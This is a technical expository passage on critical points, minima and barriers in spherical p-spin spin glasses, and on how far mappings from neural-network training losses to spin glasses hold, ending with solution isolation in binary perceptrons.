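For $p = 3$ the complexity of all critical points is $\frac12 \ln 2 \approx 0.347$, and that of the minima is $\frac12 \ln 2 - \frac13 \approx 0.0132$. In dimension $N = 1{,}000$ this gives about $e^{13}$ minima among $e^{347}$ critical points. These figures include only the part of the exponent proportional to $N$. At this size, corrections that grow more slowly than $N$ can change the number of minima by a large factor, but minima remain a tiny share of the total.

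The complexity of the minima increases with energy up to the threshold $-E_\infty$, so almost all of them have an energy per dimension near that value. The gap between the threshold and the ground state energy depends strongly on $p$.

| $p$ | Threshold | Ground state | Gap as a share of the ground state's depth | Complexity of minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $-1.633$ | $-1.657$ | 1.4% | 0.013 |
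| 10 | $-1.897$ | $-2.135$ | 11% | 0.299 |
| 100 | $-1.990$ | $-2.731$ | 27% | 1.318 |

A larger $p$ gives more minima and makes the typical one worse relative to the ground state, approaching the Random Energy Model, where the typical minimum has an energy per spin near zero. It is fair to say that almost all minima are nearly as good as the best for $p = 3$, but not for $p = 100$.

These are shares of all minima. Each minimum counts equally, however easy it is to reach from random starting points, so the shares alone don't determine where gradient descent stops.

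### Average counts and typical samples

The Kac-Rice formula gives the number of minima averaged over all possible couplings, and a few extreme samples can dominate this average. If one sample in $e^N$ had $e^{3N}$ minima and the rest had none, the average would still be $e^{2N}$. Independent energies rule this out in the Random Energy Model, but the spherical model needs a different argument because its energies are correlated.

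Subag (2015), in *The Complexity of Spherical p-Spin Models*, proved that the number of critical points is close to its average in almost every sample, for any $p \ge 3$ and any energy between the ground state and the threshold. He did this by calculating the average of the squared number and showing that it equals the square of the average in the limit.

The square of the number of critical points counts pairs of them, so the proof also shows how pairs are arranged. Subag applied the Kac-Rice formula to two points at once and sorted the pairs by overlap. Pairs with overlap near 0 dominate the count. The energies and Hessians at two such points are almost independent, so the average of the square approximately equals the square of the average.

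*The number of saddles of the spherical p-spin model* (Auffinger and Gold, 2020) extends the result to saddles of any fixed index in the energy range where they occur. *Concentration of the complexity of spherical pure p-spin models at arbitrary energies* (Subag and Zeitouni, 2021) gives the same conclusion for the total number of critical points above the threshold if $p$ is large enough ($p \ge 32$, according to Subag's review).

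All these proofs assume Gaussian couplings. With other distributions, an extremely unlikely event can make the average number of critical points infinite. Suppose each coupling is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, with $p = 3$ and $N = 1{,}000$. All billion couplings are $+1$ with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. The energy is then proportional to the cube of $\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_N$, and every point where that sum is zero is a critical point. There are infinitely many such points, so the average is infinite.

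Chen, Lu and Sen (2026), in *Universality of Annealed Complexity in the Spherical Pure p-Spin Model*, use this example to show the limits of their theorem. They proved that mixing any amount of bell-curve randomness into the couplings restores the usual average count, provided the other component satisfies a condition on its tails, as coin tosses do. They also cite a construction by Kim in which the condition fails. Its couplings have a smooth distribution that matches the bell curve in its first $2p$ moments, yet in some energy range the average count grows exponentially faster than the usual one.

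### One global minimum and very many near-global ones

The spherical $p$-spin model has exponentially many minima, almost all nearly as good as the best, but it has only one global minimum when $p$ is odd and two when $p$ is even. There are two for even $p$ because $H(-\sigma) = H(\sigma)$, so the point opposite any critical point on the sphere is also a critical point with the same energy.

Subag and Zeitouni (2015), in *The extremal process of critical points*, showed that the energies closest to the ground state have the same statistics as the lowest of a long list of independent random numbers, as in the Random Energy Model. Their formulas imply that, for $p = 3$, the second-lowest minimum lies on average about 1.6 energy units above the lowest in any large dimension $N$. The ground-state energy is about $-1.657N$. Since the gap between the two minima does not grow with $N$, their energies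 per dimension become nearly equal when $N$ is large.

Each further unit of energy multiplies the number of minima by about 1.9. In dimension one million, roughly $e^{1030}$ minima have an energy within 0.1% of the ground state's, a tiny fraction of the total of about $e^{13{,}000}$. The typical minimum is near the threshold and falls short of the ground state by 1.4%, a percentage that does not shrink as the dimension grows. Most minima are therefore good but not near-global in the strict sense.

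The deepest minima of a sample are also far apart. Subag and Zeitouni use the fact that the largest overlap between any two of them, leaving aside opposite pairs, tends to zero as $N$ grows. So two of these minima typically overlap no more than two random points on the sphere.

*On the energy landscape of the mixed even p-spin model* (Chen, Handschy and Lerman, 2017) studies a family of models with up-or-down spins that includes the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. Here too, the best configuration is unique, up to reversing all the spins, but many others are nearly as good. For any small margin, the number of configurations whose energy per spin is within that margin of the best grows exponentially with $N$, even counting only configurations that are nearly orthogonal to one another. These configurations need not all be local minima.

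### Barriers between the minima

The layers give a lower bound on the barriers. A path out of the ground state's valley has to cross a saddle, even if it takes the lowest pass. Since there are no saddles below $-E_1 N$, the path must climb at least

$$N(E_0 - E_1).$$

For $p = 3$ this is about $0.0041N$, or 4 energy units in dimension 1,000 and 4,100 in dimension one million.

The same argument applies to any minimum below $-E_1$. For $p = 3$, these minima lie in the lowest sixth of the band between the ground state and the threshold, and they make up a vanishingly small share of all minima. The argument gives no bound for a typical minimum near the threshold, where saddles of every fixed index have about the same energy.

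According to Subag's review, the set of configurations below a sufficiently low energy, near the ground state, breaks into separate pieces, each containing exactly one critical point, a minimum. At low temperature, the system's equilibrium probability concentrates on thin bands around the few deepest minima.

The system needs rare thermal jumps to move between such minima. According to *Triplets of local minima in a high-dimensional random landscape*, these jumps take a time exponentially long in $N$. *Spectral Gap Bounds for Langevin Dynamics in Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses* (2026) credits Gheissari and Jagannath (2019) with proving that the spectral gap, the rate at which thermal motion brings the system to equilibrium, is exponentially small.

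Minima below the threshold have no exactly flat directions. At the ground state for $p = 3$, the Hessian's eigenvalues run from about 0.07 to 9.87. The smallest eigenvalues approach zero as the energy rises towards the threshold, so a typical minimum has some directions that are almost flat.

### Mixed models

A mixed model is a weighted sum of p-spin energies with different values of $p$. Its covariance is $N\xi(R)$, where $\xi$ is a power series in the overlap $R$ instead of the single power $R^p$.

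In a mixture of terms with different $p$, the energy of a critical point no longer determines its curvature. In the pure model, every term shrinks at the same rate as a point moves towards the centre of the sphere, so the energy fixes how far the semicircle of Hessian eigenvalues shifts. In a mixture, the terms shrink at different rates, so two critical points with the same energy can have different shifts. One may be a minimum while the other has thousands of downward directions.

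As a result, there is no longer a single threshold with all the properties of $-E_\infty$. Bray and Dean found that, for random functions on flat space, most minima generally lie above the energy at which minima become the most common kind of critical point, whereas in the pure model most minima lie at that energy. Similarly, *On the topology of solutions to random continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) locates the energy at which the set of configurations at a given energy breaks into many pieces. This energy equals the threshold in pure models but generally lies above it in mixed models.

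*Complexity of random smooth functions on the high-dimensional sphere* (2011) divides mixtures into "pure-like" ones, whose lowest energies have the same layered structure as the pure model, and "full" ones. Subag pointed out in a 2015 paper that a full mixture has a range of energies where the average number of critical points is exponentially large although almost no sample has any, so the average predicts a ground state that is too low. For mixtures close to a pure model, Ben Arous, Subag and Zeitouni proved that the average number is accurate near the ground state, up to factors that grow more slowly than exponentially.

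Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, found similar layers for random functions on flat space rather than a sphere, provided that the region where one counts critical points grows fast enough with the dimension.

The exponential number of critical points, however, does not survive every change to the landscape. Fyodorov added a quadratic bowl of strength $\mu$ to a random function and calculated the complexity

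$$\Sigma(\mu) = \frac12\left(\frac{\mu^2}{J^2} - 1\right) - \ln\frac{\mu}{J} \quad \text{for } \mu < J,$$

where $J$ measures the typical curvature of the random part. At half the critical strength the complexity is 0.318, which means about $e^{318}$ critical points in dimension 1,000. At $\mu = J$ it reaches zero and stays there for any stronger bowl. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of a network's weights, adds a bowl of this shape to the training loss.

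## How a neural network was turned into a spin glass and what was left out

The theorems about the spherical p-spin model describe a polynomial with random coefficients, so they apply to a neural network only if its training loss has the same form. Choromanska and colleagues derived that form by making simplifying assumptions, with the degree $p$ of the polynomial equal to the number of layers of weights. Several of these assumptions are false for any real network. One of them, that every path through the network has its own independent input, is a major reason the spin glass has separate minima.

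### The output as a sum over paths

The network in their argument has one output and sorts inputs into two classes. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the rectified linear function (ReLU), $\max(0, x)$, which passes on a positive sum unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Let $H$ be the number of layers of weights, so a network with one hidden layer has $H = 2$.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has six weights. Let $a$ and $b$ lead from the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the first hidden unit, $c$ and $d$ from the same inputs to the second, and $e$ and $f$ from the two hidden units to the output. If every unit is active, the output is

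$$a e\, x_1 + b e\, x_2 + c f\, x_1 + d f\, x_2 .$$

Each term is the product of an input and the weights along one path from that input to the output. If a hidden unit's sum is negative, the terms for paths through that unit become zero. With $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$, $a = b = c = 1$, $d = -1$, $e = 2$ and $f = 5$, the first hidden unit's sum is 3 and the second's is $-1$. Only the first two terms remain, so the output is $2 + 4 = 6$.

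For a network of any size the same expansion is

$$Y = q \sum_{i=1}^{n_0} \sum_{j=1}^{\gamma} X_i\, A_{i,j} \prod_{k=1}^{H} w^{(k)}_{i,j},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of inputs, $\gamma$ is the number of paths that start at each input, and $q$ is a constant that sets the scale. The switch $A_{i,j}$ is 1 if every unit on the path is active and 0 otherwise. This step involves no approximation. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output is a polynomial of degree $H$ in the weights.

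The energy of the p-spin model is also a sum of products of $p$ variables, with coefficients that stay fixed as the variables change. But the p-spin energy includes every possible product, each with an independent random coefficient. A network has neither property, so Choromanska and colleagues had to assume both.

### Independent inputs and random switches

Choromanska and colleagues first assume that the inputs are random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. They then give every path its own independent input. In the small network, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each appear on two paths, so this assumption replaces them with four independent numbers. In a network with 784 inputs (the number of pixels in a standard image of a handwritten digit), 500 hidden units and one output, it replaces 784 pixel values with 392,000 independent numbers. The researchers acknowledge that paths in real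 networks depend strongly on each other, and say it is unclear how to include these dependencies in the analysis.

Next they treat each switch as a coin toss that comes up 1 with the same probability $\rho$ on every path, whatever the inputs. Averaging over the tosses replaces every $A_{i,j}$ with the constant $\rho$. In a real network, the input and the weights together decide which units are active. All 784 paths through a hidden unit share its switch, so one image sets only 500 hidden switches, compared with 392,000 tosses in the model. The averaging also removes the boundaries in weight space where a unit turns on or off and one polynomial replaces another.

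Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2021) tested part of this assumption in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*. If the switches were independent and equally likely to be on, each unit would be active on about the same share of inputs, and each input would activate about the same share of units. They measured both shares in a five-layer fully connected network and a convolutional network, with random and trained weights, on digit images and random inputs. In the ReLU networks, the share of units that an input activated varied little between inputs in nearly all cases. The share of inputs that activated a unit varied widely between units, except in the fully connected network with random weights and random inputs. They conclude that some realistic networks clearly violate the assumption. Even equal shares would not establish it, because paths through the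 same unit would still switch together.

### Fewer distinct weights

The random inputs now supply one coupling per path, but the paths of a real network give only some of the possible products of weights. For example, no path includes two weights from the same layer. Two further assumptions add the missing products.

According to the redundancy assumption, a much smaller set of distinct values can stand in for all the weights without much loss of accuracy. Let $\Psi$ be the number of paths from all inputs to the output. Choromanska and colleagues choose the number of distinct values to be

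$$\Lambda = \Psi^{1/H},$$

because $\Lambda$ values form exactly $\Lambda^H = \Psi$ ordered products of length $H$, one for each path. According to the uniformity assumption, the values are spread so evenly over the network that each product occurs about equally often.

The small network has four paths and $H = 2$, so $\Lambda = 2$ and its six weights must share two values. Setting $a = c = e = u_1$ and $b = d = f = u_2$ gives each of the four ordered products once. With an independent input for each path, the output, apart from constant factors, becomes

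$$X_{11} u_1^2 + X_{21} u_2 u_1 + X_{12} u_1 u_2 + X_{22} u_2^2 .$$

This is the energy of a 2-spin model with two coordinates. In a real network with these weights, the two hidden units would have identical incoming weights and always compute the same number.

The reduction is much larger in the network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units. It has $784 \times 500 + 500 = 392{,}500$ weights and 392,000 paths, so $\Lambda = \sqrt{392{,}000} \approx 626$. Choromanska and colleagues support the redundancy assumption with earlier findings that up to 95% of a large network's weights are redundant. Removing 95% would leave about 19,600 weights, but the mapping keeps only 626, or 0.16% of the original number. Each coordinate of the spin glass represents about 627 weights that have to move together.

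Two bounds limit how much these replacements change the network's output. If the reduced network classifies at most 5% of examples differently from the original, the correlation between the two networks' predicted classes is at least 0.82. If each product occurs between half and twice as often as an even spread would require, the correlation between the reduced network's output and the output under an even spread is at least 0.25. But these correlations do not limit the number of minima, which depends on slopes. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple to a smooth bowl with one minimum can create thousands of minima while leaving the original and rippled functions almost perfectly correlated.

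The last condition on the weights is the spherical constraint, which fixes the sum of the squares of the $\Lambda$ values. Baskerville and colleagues consider it easy to justify because weight decay also limits the size of the weights. However, weight decay only penalises large weights and does not fix this sum.

### From the output to the loss

The output is now a random polynomial on a sphere, but training lowers the loss. Choromanska and colleagues treat two loss functions, one of which is the absolute loss $|Y_t - Y|$, where $Y_t$ is the correct output. They set $Y_t$ to $S$ for the first class and $-S$ for the second, where $S$ is the largest output that the simplified network can reach on the sphere. The output can't overshoot these targets, so the absolute value drops out and the loss is $S - Y$ for the first class and $S + Y$ for the second.

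The hinge loss is $\max(0, 1 - Y_t Y)$ with correct outputs of $1$ and $-1$. They model the choice between zero and $1 - Y_t Y$ as another coin toss, independent of the output. Both losses then equal a constant plus a multiple of the polynomial. A bell curve centred on zero is symmetric, so the sign of the label makes no difference to the statistics. After rescaling, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(u) = \Lambda^{-(H-1)/2} \sum_{i_1} \cdots \sum_{i_H} X_{i_1 \dots i_H}\, u_{i_1} \cdots u_{i_H}, \qquad u_1^2 + \dots + u_\Lambda^2 = \Lambda ,$$

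where $u_1, \dots, u_\Lambda$ are the rescaled distinct weights and every index runs from 1 to $\Lambda$. This is the spherical p-spin model with $p = H$ and dimension $\Lambda$.

The conversion removes the hinge loss's lower bound of zero. The original loss is exactly zero for all weights that classify the example correctly with enough margin, so its lowest level can be a large flat region. The simplified loss keeps falling beyond that point to one or two ground states.

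The formula also leaves out the number of training examples, because it contains a single random input. If the loss were an average over $m$ independent random examples, with all the other assumptions in place, each coupling would be an average of $m$ draws from a bell curve. That average also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation $\sqrt m$ times smaller. A million examples would give the same kind of landscape as one example, but a thousand times flatter. In a real network, more examples put more constraints on the same weights, and beyond some number the network can't fit them all.

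### Predictions

With the loss in this form, Choromanska and colleagues could apply the theorems about layers and the threshold. In a large network, practically all minima should lie between the ground state and the threshold, and practically all critical points above the threshold should be saddles with many downward directions.

They infer that gradient descent easily leaves the high saddles and reaches a good minimum in the band. High barriers then keep it from reaching the global minimum. They consider this harmless because the global minimum often overfits.

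The theorems concern the numbers and heights of critical points, and do not establish that gradient descent reaches the band. Choromanska and colleagues conjecture that it does, and that minima in the band have low test error. The model can't predict test error because it has no test data and no relation between inputs and labels. Choromanska and colleagues think the similar behaviour of trained networks and simulated spin glasses supports the connection despite its assumptions.

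The predictions also depend on depth, because the typical minimum of the p-spin model is worse relative to the ground state when $p$ is larger. If the mapping held for very deep networks, it would predict that most of their minima are considerably worse than the best one.

### A network with one hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer has $H = 2$, which gives a spin glass with two spins per term. This spin glass has only two minima, both global. With 784 inputs and 500 hidden units, $\Lambda \approx 626$, so there are about 1,250 critical points in all. In large systems, the threshold and the ground state both lie at $-1.414$ per dimension, so there is no band between them. Choromanska and colleagues checked their predictions only on networks with one hidden layer, although they plotted the theory for $H = 3$.

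This case is simple enough to show the effect of giving every path its own input. Keep the averaged switches and the simplified loss, and put all 392,500 weights on a sphere, but let the paths share the 784 pixel values of one image $x$. Apart from constants, the energy is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{500} v_k\, (W_k \cdot x),$$

where $W_k$ is the list of weights into hidden unit $k$ and $v_k$ is the weight from that unit to the output. It is still a quadratic form, so its minima are the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalue. Each hidden unit supplies one of these, in which $W_k$ points along $x$ and has length $v_k$. All 500 have the same eigenvalue, so any combination of them with the right total length is also a minimum. The minima therefore form a connected sphere of 499 dimensions, while the model with independent inputs has two isolated points.

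ReLU networks have further symmetries that the spin glass lacks. Reordering the 500 hidden units changes the weights but not the output, so any minimum whose hidden units all differ has $500!$ copies, about $10^{1134}$, with exactly the same loss. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weight out of it also leaves the output unchanged, so each hidden unit adds a flat direction unless the weights are constrained. In the spin glass, swapping two coordinates changes the energy because the couplings are independent. Its only symmetry is reversing all the signs, which leaves the energy unchanged only when $H$ is even.

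### The open problem and Kawaguchi's reply

Later in 2015, three of the five researchers repeated in *Open Problem* (Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous, 2015) that the connection rests on possibly unrealistic assumptions. They asked whether others could drop some of these assumptions and still connect the two models. They listed seven assumptions and singled out two as unrealistic: that paths do not share inputs, and that a path's activity does not depend on the input data.

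Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, pointed out that the spin-glass loss leaves out two essential parts of the learning problem, the correct outputs and the nonlinear activation function. Without the correct outputs, the loss has the same value whatever the network is supposed to learn.

Kawaguchi then turned to deep linear networks, whose units output their weighted sums unchanged. Such a network can compute only a linear function of its input, however many layers it has, but its loss is still a nonconvex function of the weights. Kawaguchi proved that, with squared error, every local minimum is a global minimum and every other critical point is a saddle, for networks of any depth and any layer widths. The theorem requires at least as many inputs as outputs, and conditions on the data that Kawaguchi considers easy to satisfy. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik had conjectured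 the central claim in 1989.

The two-weight loss $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$ is a small example, with a curve of global minima and a saddle at the origin. A third layer makes the saddle harder to leave. All second derivatives of $(w_1 w_2 w_3 - 1)^2$ are zero at the origin, so the Hessian can't be used to find a downward direction there, although the loss falls if all three weights grow together. Moving each weight from 0 to 0.1 lowers the loss from 1 to 0.998, compared with 0.980 for two weights. Kawaguchi proved that saddles with no negative Hessian eigenvalues exist in all linear networks with more than one hidden layer, and never occur in those with exactly one.

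To extend the theorem to ReLU networks, Kawaguchi kept weaker versions of two of the seven assumptions. He assumed that every path is active with the same probability, and that whether a path is active is independent of the inputs and weights. Averaging over which paths are active then turns the ReLU network into a linear one, so every local minimum of the resulting loss is global. The inputs can be any data that meet the theorem's conditions, all paths share the same inputs, and the correct outputs remain in the loss.

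The result requires an unusual definition of the loss. Kawaguchi averages the network's output over the random switches before squaring the error. If the output is 0 or 2 with equal probability and the correct answer is 1, the averaged output has no error, although the real output is always wrong by 1. The result therefore describes a network whose random switching adds nothing to the loss, and Kawaguchi acknowledges a gap between the theory and practice. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, add that the theorem for linear networks does not extend to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

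Both arguments average out the switches, so the comparison is still informative. Kawaguchi's landscape can have infinitely many minima, all equally good, while the landscape of Choromanska and colleagues has exponentially many at different heights. The difference comes from the assumptions that Kawaguchi dropped, such as the independent inputs and the reduced set of weights. The mapping is therefore weak evidence that real networks have separate minima with barriers between them. A decade later, Huang and Deng still describe the mapping's assumptions of independence and redundancy as "unverified for practical architectures".

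### Sparse random networks

Chaudhari and Soatto (2015), in *On the Energy Landscape of Deep Networks*, try to avoid the assumption about inputs by studying networks in which most weights are zero and the rest are random. A network with $p$ hidden layers of $n$ units has on average $n^{1/p}$ non-zero weights per unit. With six hidden layers of 1,000 units, that is about three per unit. Paths still share inputs in such a network, but Chaudhari and Soatto show that the shared ones contribute little to the loss. The loss then has the same distribution as a p-spin energy, apart from an additive constant and a scale.

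This version has its own simplifications. The correct label is chosen by coin toss, so there is again nothing to learn. The weights are random, whereas training would make them depend on the data. The spins are the roughly $n$ values that a weight may take, so a spin does not correspond to a particular connection. Chaudhari and Soatto also approximate these values as a point on a sphere.

They use the model to design a training method. In a spin glass, an external magnetic field adds a term $h \cdot \sigma$ to the energy, where $h$ is a fixed vector. Fyodorov had shown that a random field with a standard deviation above

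$$\nu_c = J\sqrt{p(p-2)}$$

per coordinate, where $J$ is the scale of the couplings, leaves on average only two critical points, one minimum and one maximum. Well below $\nu_c$ there are exponentially many critical points, and in a narrow range around it their number grows only in proportion to $n$. The method, called AnnealSGD, adds a random field of about 1.4 times the critical strength to the gradient at the start of training and gradually reduces it to zero.

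AnnealSGD lowered the test error of convolutional networks on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), although these networks are very different from sparse random ones. An idea from spin-glass theory therefore helped in practice, but this is only indirect evidence about the loss landscape. Chaudhari and Soatto note that any loss becomes simple if a strong enough extra term overwhelms the data.

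### Depth with a fixed number of weights

Becker, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *Geometry of energy landscapes and the optimizability of deep neural networks*, kept the original assumptions and asked how the landscape changes if a network becomes deeper without gaining weights. They made the input layer and all hidden layers equally wide. $\Lambda$ is then the width of a layer, because a network with $H$ layers of weights has $\Lambda^H$ paths. A network with ten layers of weights and 1,000 units per layer has about nine million weights, but its spin glass has only 1,000 dimensions.

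They derive the number of critical points as

$$\frac{(H-1)^{\Lambda} - 1}{H - 2}.$$

With the number of weights fixed, a deeper network is narrower. In large networks, the number of critical points rises with depth until there are about eight layers of weights, then falls. Becker and colleagues conclude that very deep networks are easier to optimise because they have fewer critical points that can trap the search.

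Their formula comes from Bézout's theorem on systems of polynomial equations, which also counts solutions with complex coordinates. Weights are real numbers, and the exponent for real critical points is only half as large. Both exponents are proportional to $\Lambda \ln(H-1)$, so the trend with depth is the same.

However, most critical points are saddles, and the minima follow a different trend. The complexity formulas for the spherical p-spin model give these figures for networks with one million weights, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than exponentially.

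| Layers of weights | Width $\Lambda$ | All critical points | Minima | Typical minimum's shortfall from the ground state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 707 | $e^{245}$ | $e^{9}$ | 1.4% |
| 10 | 333 | $e^{366}$ | $e^{100}$ | 11% |
| 100 | 100 | $e^{231}$ | $e^{132}$ | 27% |

The network with a hundred layers has far fewer critical points than the one with ten, but it has many more minima, and those minima are worse relative to the best one. Gradient descent can escape ordinary saddles but not minima, so the model does not clearly favour depth.

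Becker and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the share of low critical points that lie close to one another. This bound increases with depth, though most pairs of minima in the model are still nearly orthogonal. They also calculate that lower minima are narrower, which makes them harder to find, and that this effect weakens in deeper networks. On ten small datasets, they compared networks with two and six hidden layers, each with 726 weights. The deeper networks' minima were closer together, and their lower minima were less narrow relative to the higher ones.

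### Other activation functions and generative networks

The original argument works only for ReLU units. Baskerville and colleagues find this restriction worrying because conclusions about deep networks should not depend on one choice of activation function. They approximate any other activation function by straight pieces, each with a slope and an offset. The slopes multiply along paths as before. An offset adds a constant in the middle of the network, so it starts a shorter path that contains weights but no input. The loss becomes the usual spin-glass energy plus a polynomial of lower degree whose coefficients are not random. This extra polynomial vanishes for ReLU because both pieces of ReLU have zero offset.

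The extra term leaves the complexity, the critical values $E_0, E_1, \dots$ and the threshold unchanged. The layers are slightly less sharp, because critical points between $-E_k$ and $-E_{k+1}$ have an index of at most $k+2$, compared with $k$ in the original model. The activation function affects only the more precise count, through factors that do not change the exponential rate.

Baskerville and colleagues conclude from this result that the spin-glass form is not specific to ReLU. They also see it as a limitation, because the choice of activation function barely affects the model but can make a large difference to training in practice. They replace the single output with several, and give a heuristic argument for cross-entropy that treats the identity of the largest output as random.

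The same four researchers then modelled generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks compete. A generator turns random noise into synthetic examples, such as images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. *A Spin Glass Model for the Loss Surfaces of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2021) represents a GAN as two interacting spherical spin glasses. The discriminator's loss is one random polynomial in its own weights minus a second random polynomial in the weights of both networks. The generator's loss is that second polynomial, so a change in this term that helps one network hurts the other.

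They rely on the earlier papers to justify these energies and do not derive them from a network. In the model, they can vary the strength of the generator's noise and the share of the dimensions that belongs to the discriminator. They compared the lowest losses the model predicts with those of a real GAN trained on CIFAR-10, and suggest that the model could help with choosing such settings in practice. They say the place of spin-glass models in deep learning theory is "not yet clear", with arguments on both sides.

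In the thesis *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, Baskerville (2023) writes that before these extensions it was reasonable to see the 2015 mapping as a "parochial curiosity". Baskerville argues that the general activation functions considerably weaken the case against the mapping and that the GAN model shows its potential, but calls both models too crude for direct practical use. Baskerville also identifies two deeper problems: real networks' Hessians do not have the semicircular distribution of eigenvalues that the model implies, and the average number of critical points may not matter to an algorithm that runs for a realistic time. Baskerville notes that many later researchers no longer try to derive a spin glass from a network and instead study spin-glass models of learning directly.

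### Spin glasses built from activations and latent codes

Some recent work connects networks with spin glasses without treating the weights as spins. Li (2025), in *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks*, treats each neuron in a trained network as a spin that is up or down, with the network's weights as the couplings. This mapping is close to Hopfield's. The method draws 1,000 random configurations at each of a range of temperatures and measures their average overlap. At low temperatures, the overlap is higher for trained networks than for random ones. In one experiment on digit images, the overlap began to rise only after the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, so it responds to changes that those two measures do not reflect.

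*High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure* (Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2026) studies autoencoders. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder reconstructs the input from it. The paper holds the decoder fixed and treats the latent code as the spins. The energy is the reconstruction error for one input plus a term that controls how the codes are spread over a sphere. The paper uses this energy to sort latent codes into ordered and disordered phases, and reports better image generation and detection of unusual inputs near the boundary between the phases.

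In both cases the weights stay fixed while the spins vary. The energy is a function of the network's internal state, so its minima and barriers are different from those of the training loss.

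## Networks with binary weights, where solutions can be isolated

The mapping from a deep network to the spherical p-spin model replaces the training data with independent random couplings. A single neuron whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$ is a spin glass even without that replacement, because its disorder comes from the training set. Almost all the weight settings that fit the training set lie far from one another, much like the lowest configurations of the Random Energy Model. Fast algorithms still find solutions, apparently by reaching rare regions where solutions are dense.

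### The binary perceptron

A perceptron is a neuron that classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum. In the binary perceptron, each of the $N$ weights $w_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$. The training set has $\alpha N$ examples, each with $N$ random inputs $\xi_i$ and a label, $+1$ or $-1$, that a coin toss decides. The loss is the number of examples the neuron gets wrong, and a solution is a weight setting with zero loss. Reversing all the inputs of an example has the same effect as reversing its label, so we can take every label to be $+1$. The weights are then a solution if

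$$\sum_{i=1}^N w_i\, \xi_i > 0 \quad \text{for every example.}$$

Three weights have eight possible settings. An example with inputs $(1,1,1)$ requires at least two positive weights, which leaves four settings. A second example with inputs $(1,-1,1)$ leaves only the settings $(1,1,1)$ and $(1,-1,1)$. A third with inputs $(-1,1,1)$ leaves only the setting $(1,1,1)$.

A random example is as likely to be right as wrong for any given weights, so each example halves the number of solutions on average. The expected number is

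$$2^N \cdot 2^{-\alpha N} = 2^{(1-\alpha)N}.$$

With 1,000 weights this is about $10^{150}$ for 500 examples, $10^{30}$ for 900 and 1 for 1,000.

The capacity is the largest $\alpha$ at which a large training set almost always has a solution. The average number of solutions gives an upper bound of 1, but the true value is about 0.833. With 900 examples and 1,000 weights, practically no training set has a solution, yet the average number of solutions is about $10^{30}$. The average is so high because rare training sets, whose examples are all satisfied by similar weights, have an enormous number of solutions. For example, if all three examples above had inputs $(1,1,1)$, four settings of the weights would remain instead of one.

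Krauth and Mézard predicted a capacity of 0.833 examples per weight in 1989 with the replica method, which Parisi had used to solve the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, showed that solutions exist below this value, and Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, showed that none exist above it. Both proofs assumed numerical conditions that Shmalo (2026) later verified by computer in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600. A neuron with real weights can store two examples per weight, more than twice as many.

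### Why almost all solutions are isolated

Krauth and Mézard's calculation also implied that typical solutions lie in very small groups far from one another. Huang, Wong and Kabashima made this more precise in *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem* (2013), as did two of them in a 2014 paper, by counting the solutions at each distance from a typical one. They concluded that a typical solution and its nearest neighbor differ in a fixed fraction of the weights.

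A rough calculation shows why neighboring solutions are rare. Suppose a neuron with 1,001 weights fits 500 examples whose inputs are all $\pm 1$. Each example's weighted sum is then a positive odd number, usually in the tens. Flipping one weight changes every sum by 2, up or down, so only examples with a sum of exactly 1 can go wrong. There are about 25 of these, and each goes wrong with probability one half, so the new setting is still a solution with probability $2^{-25}$, about 1 in 30 million. With 1,001 possible flips, only about one solution in 30,000 has another solution a single flip away.

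Flipping more weights does not lead to another solution until the number flipped is a sizeable share of $N$. If $k$ weights change, the number of examples that could become misclassified grows like $\sqrt{kN}$, so the chance that all of them stay correctly classified falls like $e^{-c\sqrt{kN}}$ for some constant $c$. The number of ways to choose the $k$ weights grows only like $e^{k\ln(eN/k)}$, which is too slow to compensate when $k$ is a small fraction of $N$.

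Mathematicians first proved isolation for the symmetric binary perceptron, a variant introduced in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* (Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová, 2019). This variant requires every weighted sum to lie between $-\kappa\sqrt N$ and $\kappa\sqrt N$. Flipping the sign of every weight turns one solution into another, so the examples create no preference for one direction over its opposite, and the average number of solutions predicts the capacity correctly. For $\kappa = 1$, a random setting of the weights satisfies each example with probability 0.683, which gives a capacity of $\ln 2 / (-\ln 0.683) \approx 1.82$.

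In *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, Perkins and Xu (2021) added examples one at a time and proved that the logarithm of the number of solutions stays close to the logarithm of the average number. In *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) calculated how the number of solutions varies around its average from one training set to another. Either result is enough to prove that almost all solutions are isolated at every density below capacity.

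Neither method works for the ordinary binary perceptron, where the typical number of solutions is far below the average. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, avoid comparing the two numbers. They let the number of examples vary at random, a step the AI model GPT-6 proposed, and prove that almost all solutions are isolated at every positive density. The fraction of exceptions is at most $e^{-c\sqrt N}$ for some constant $c$, in line with the rough calculation above.

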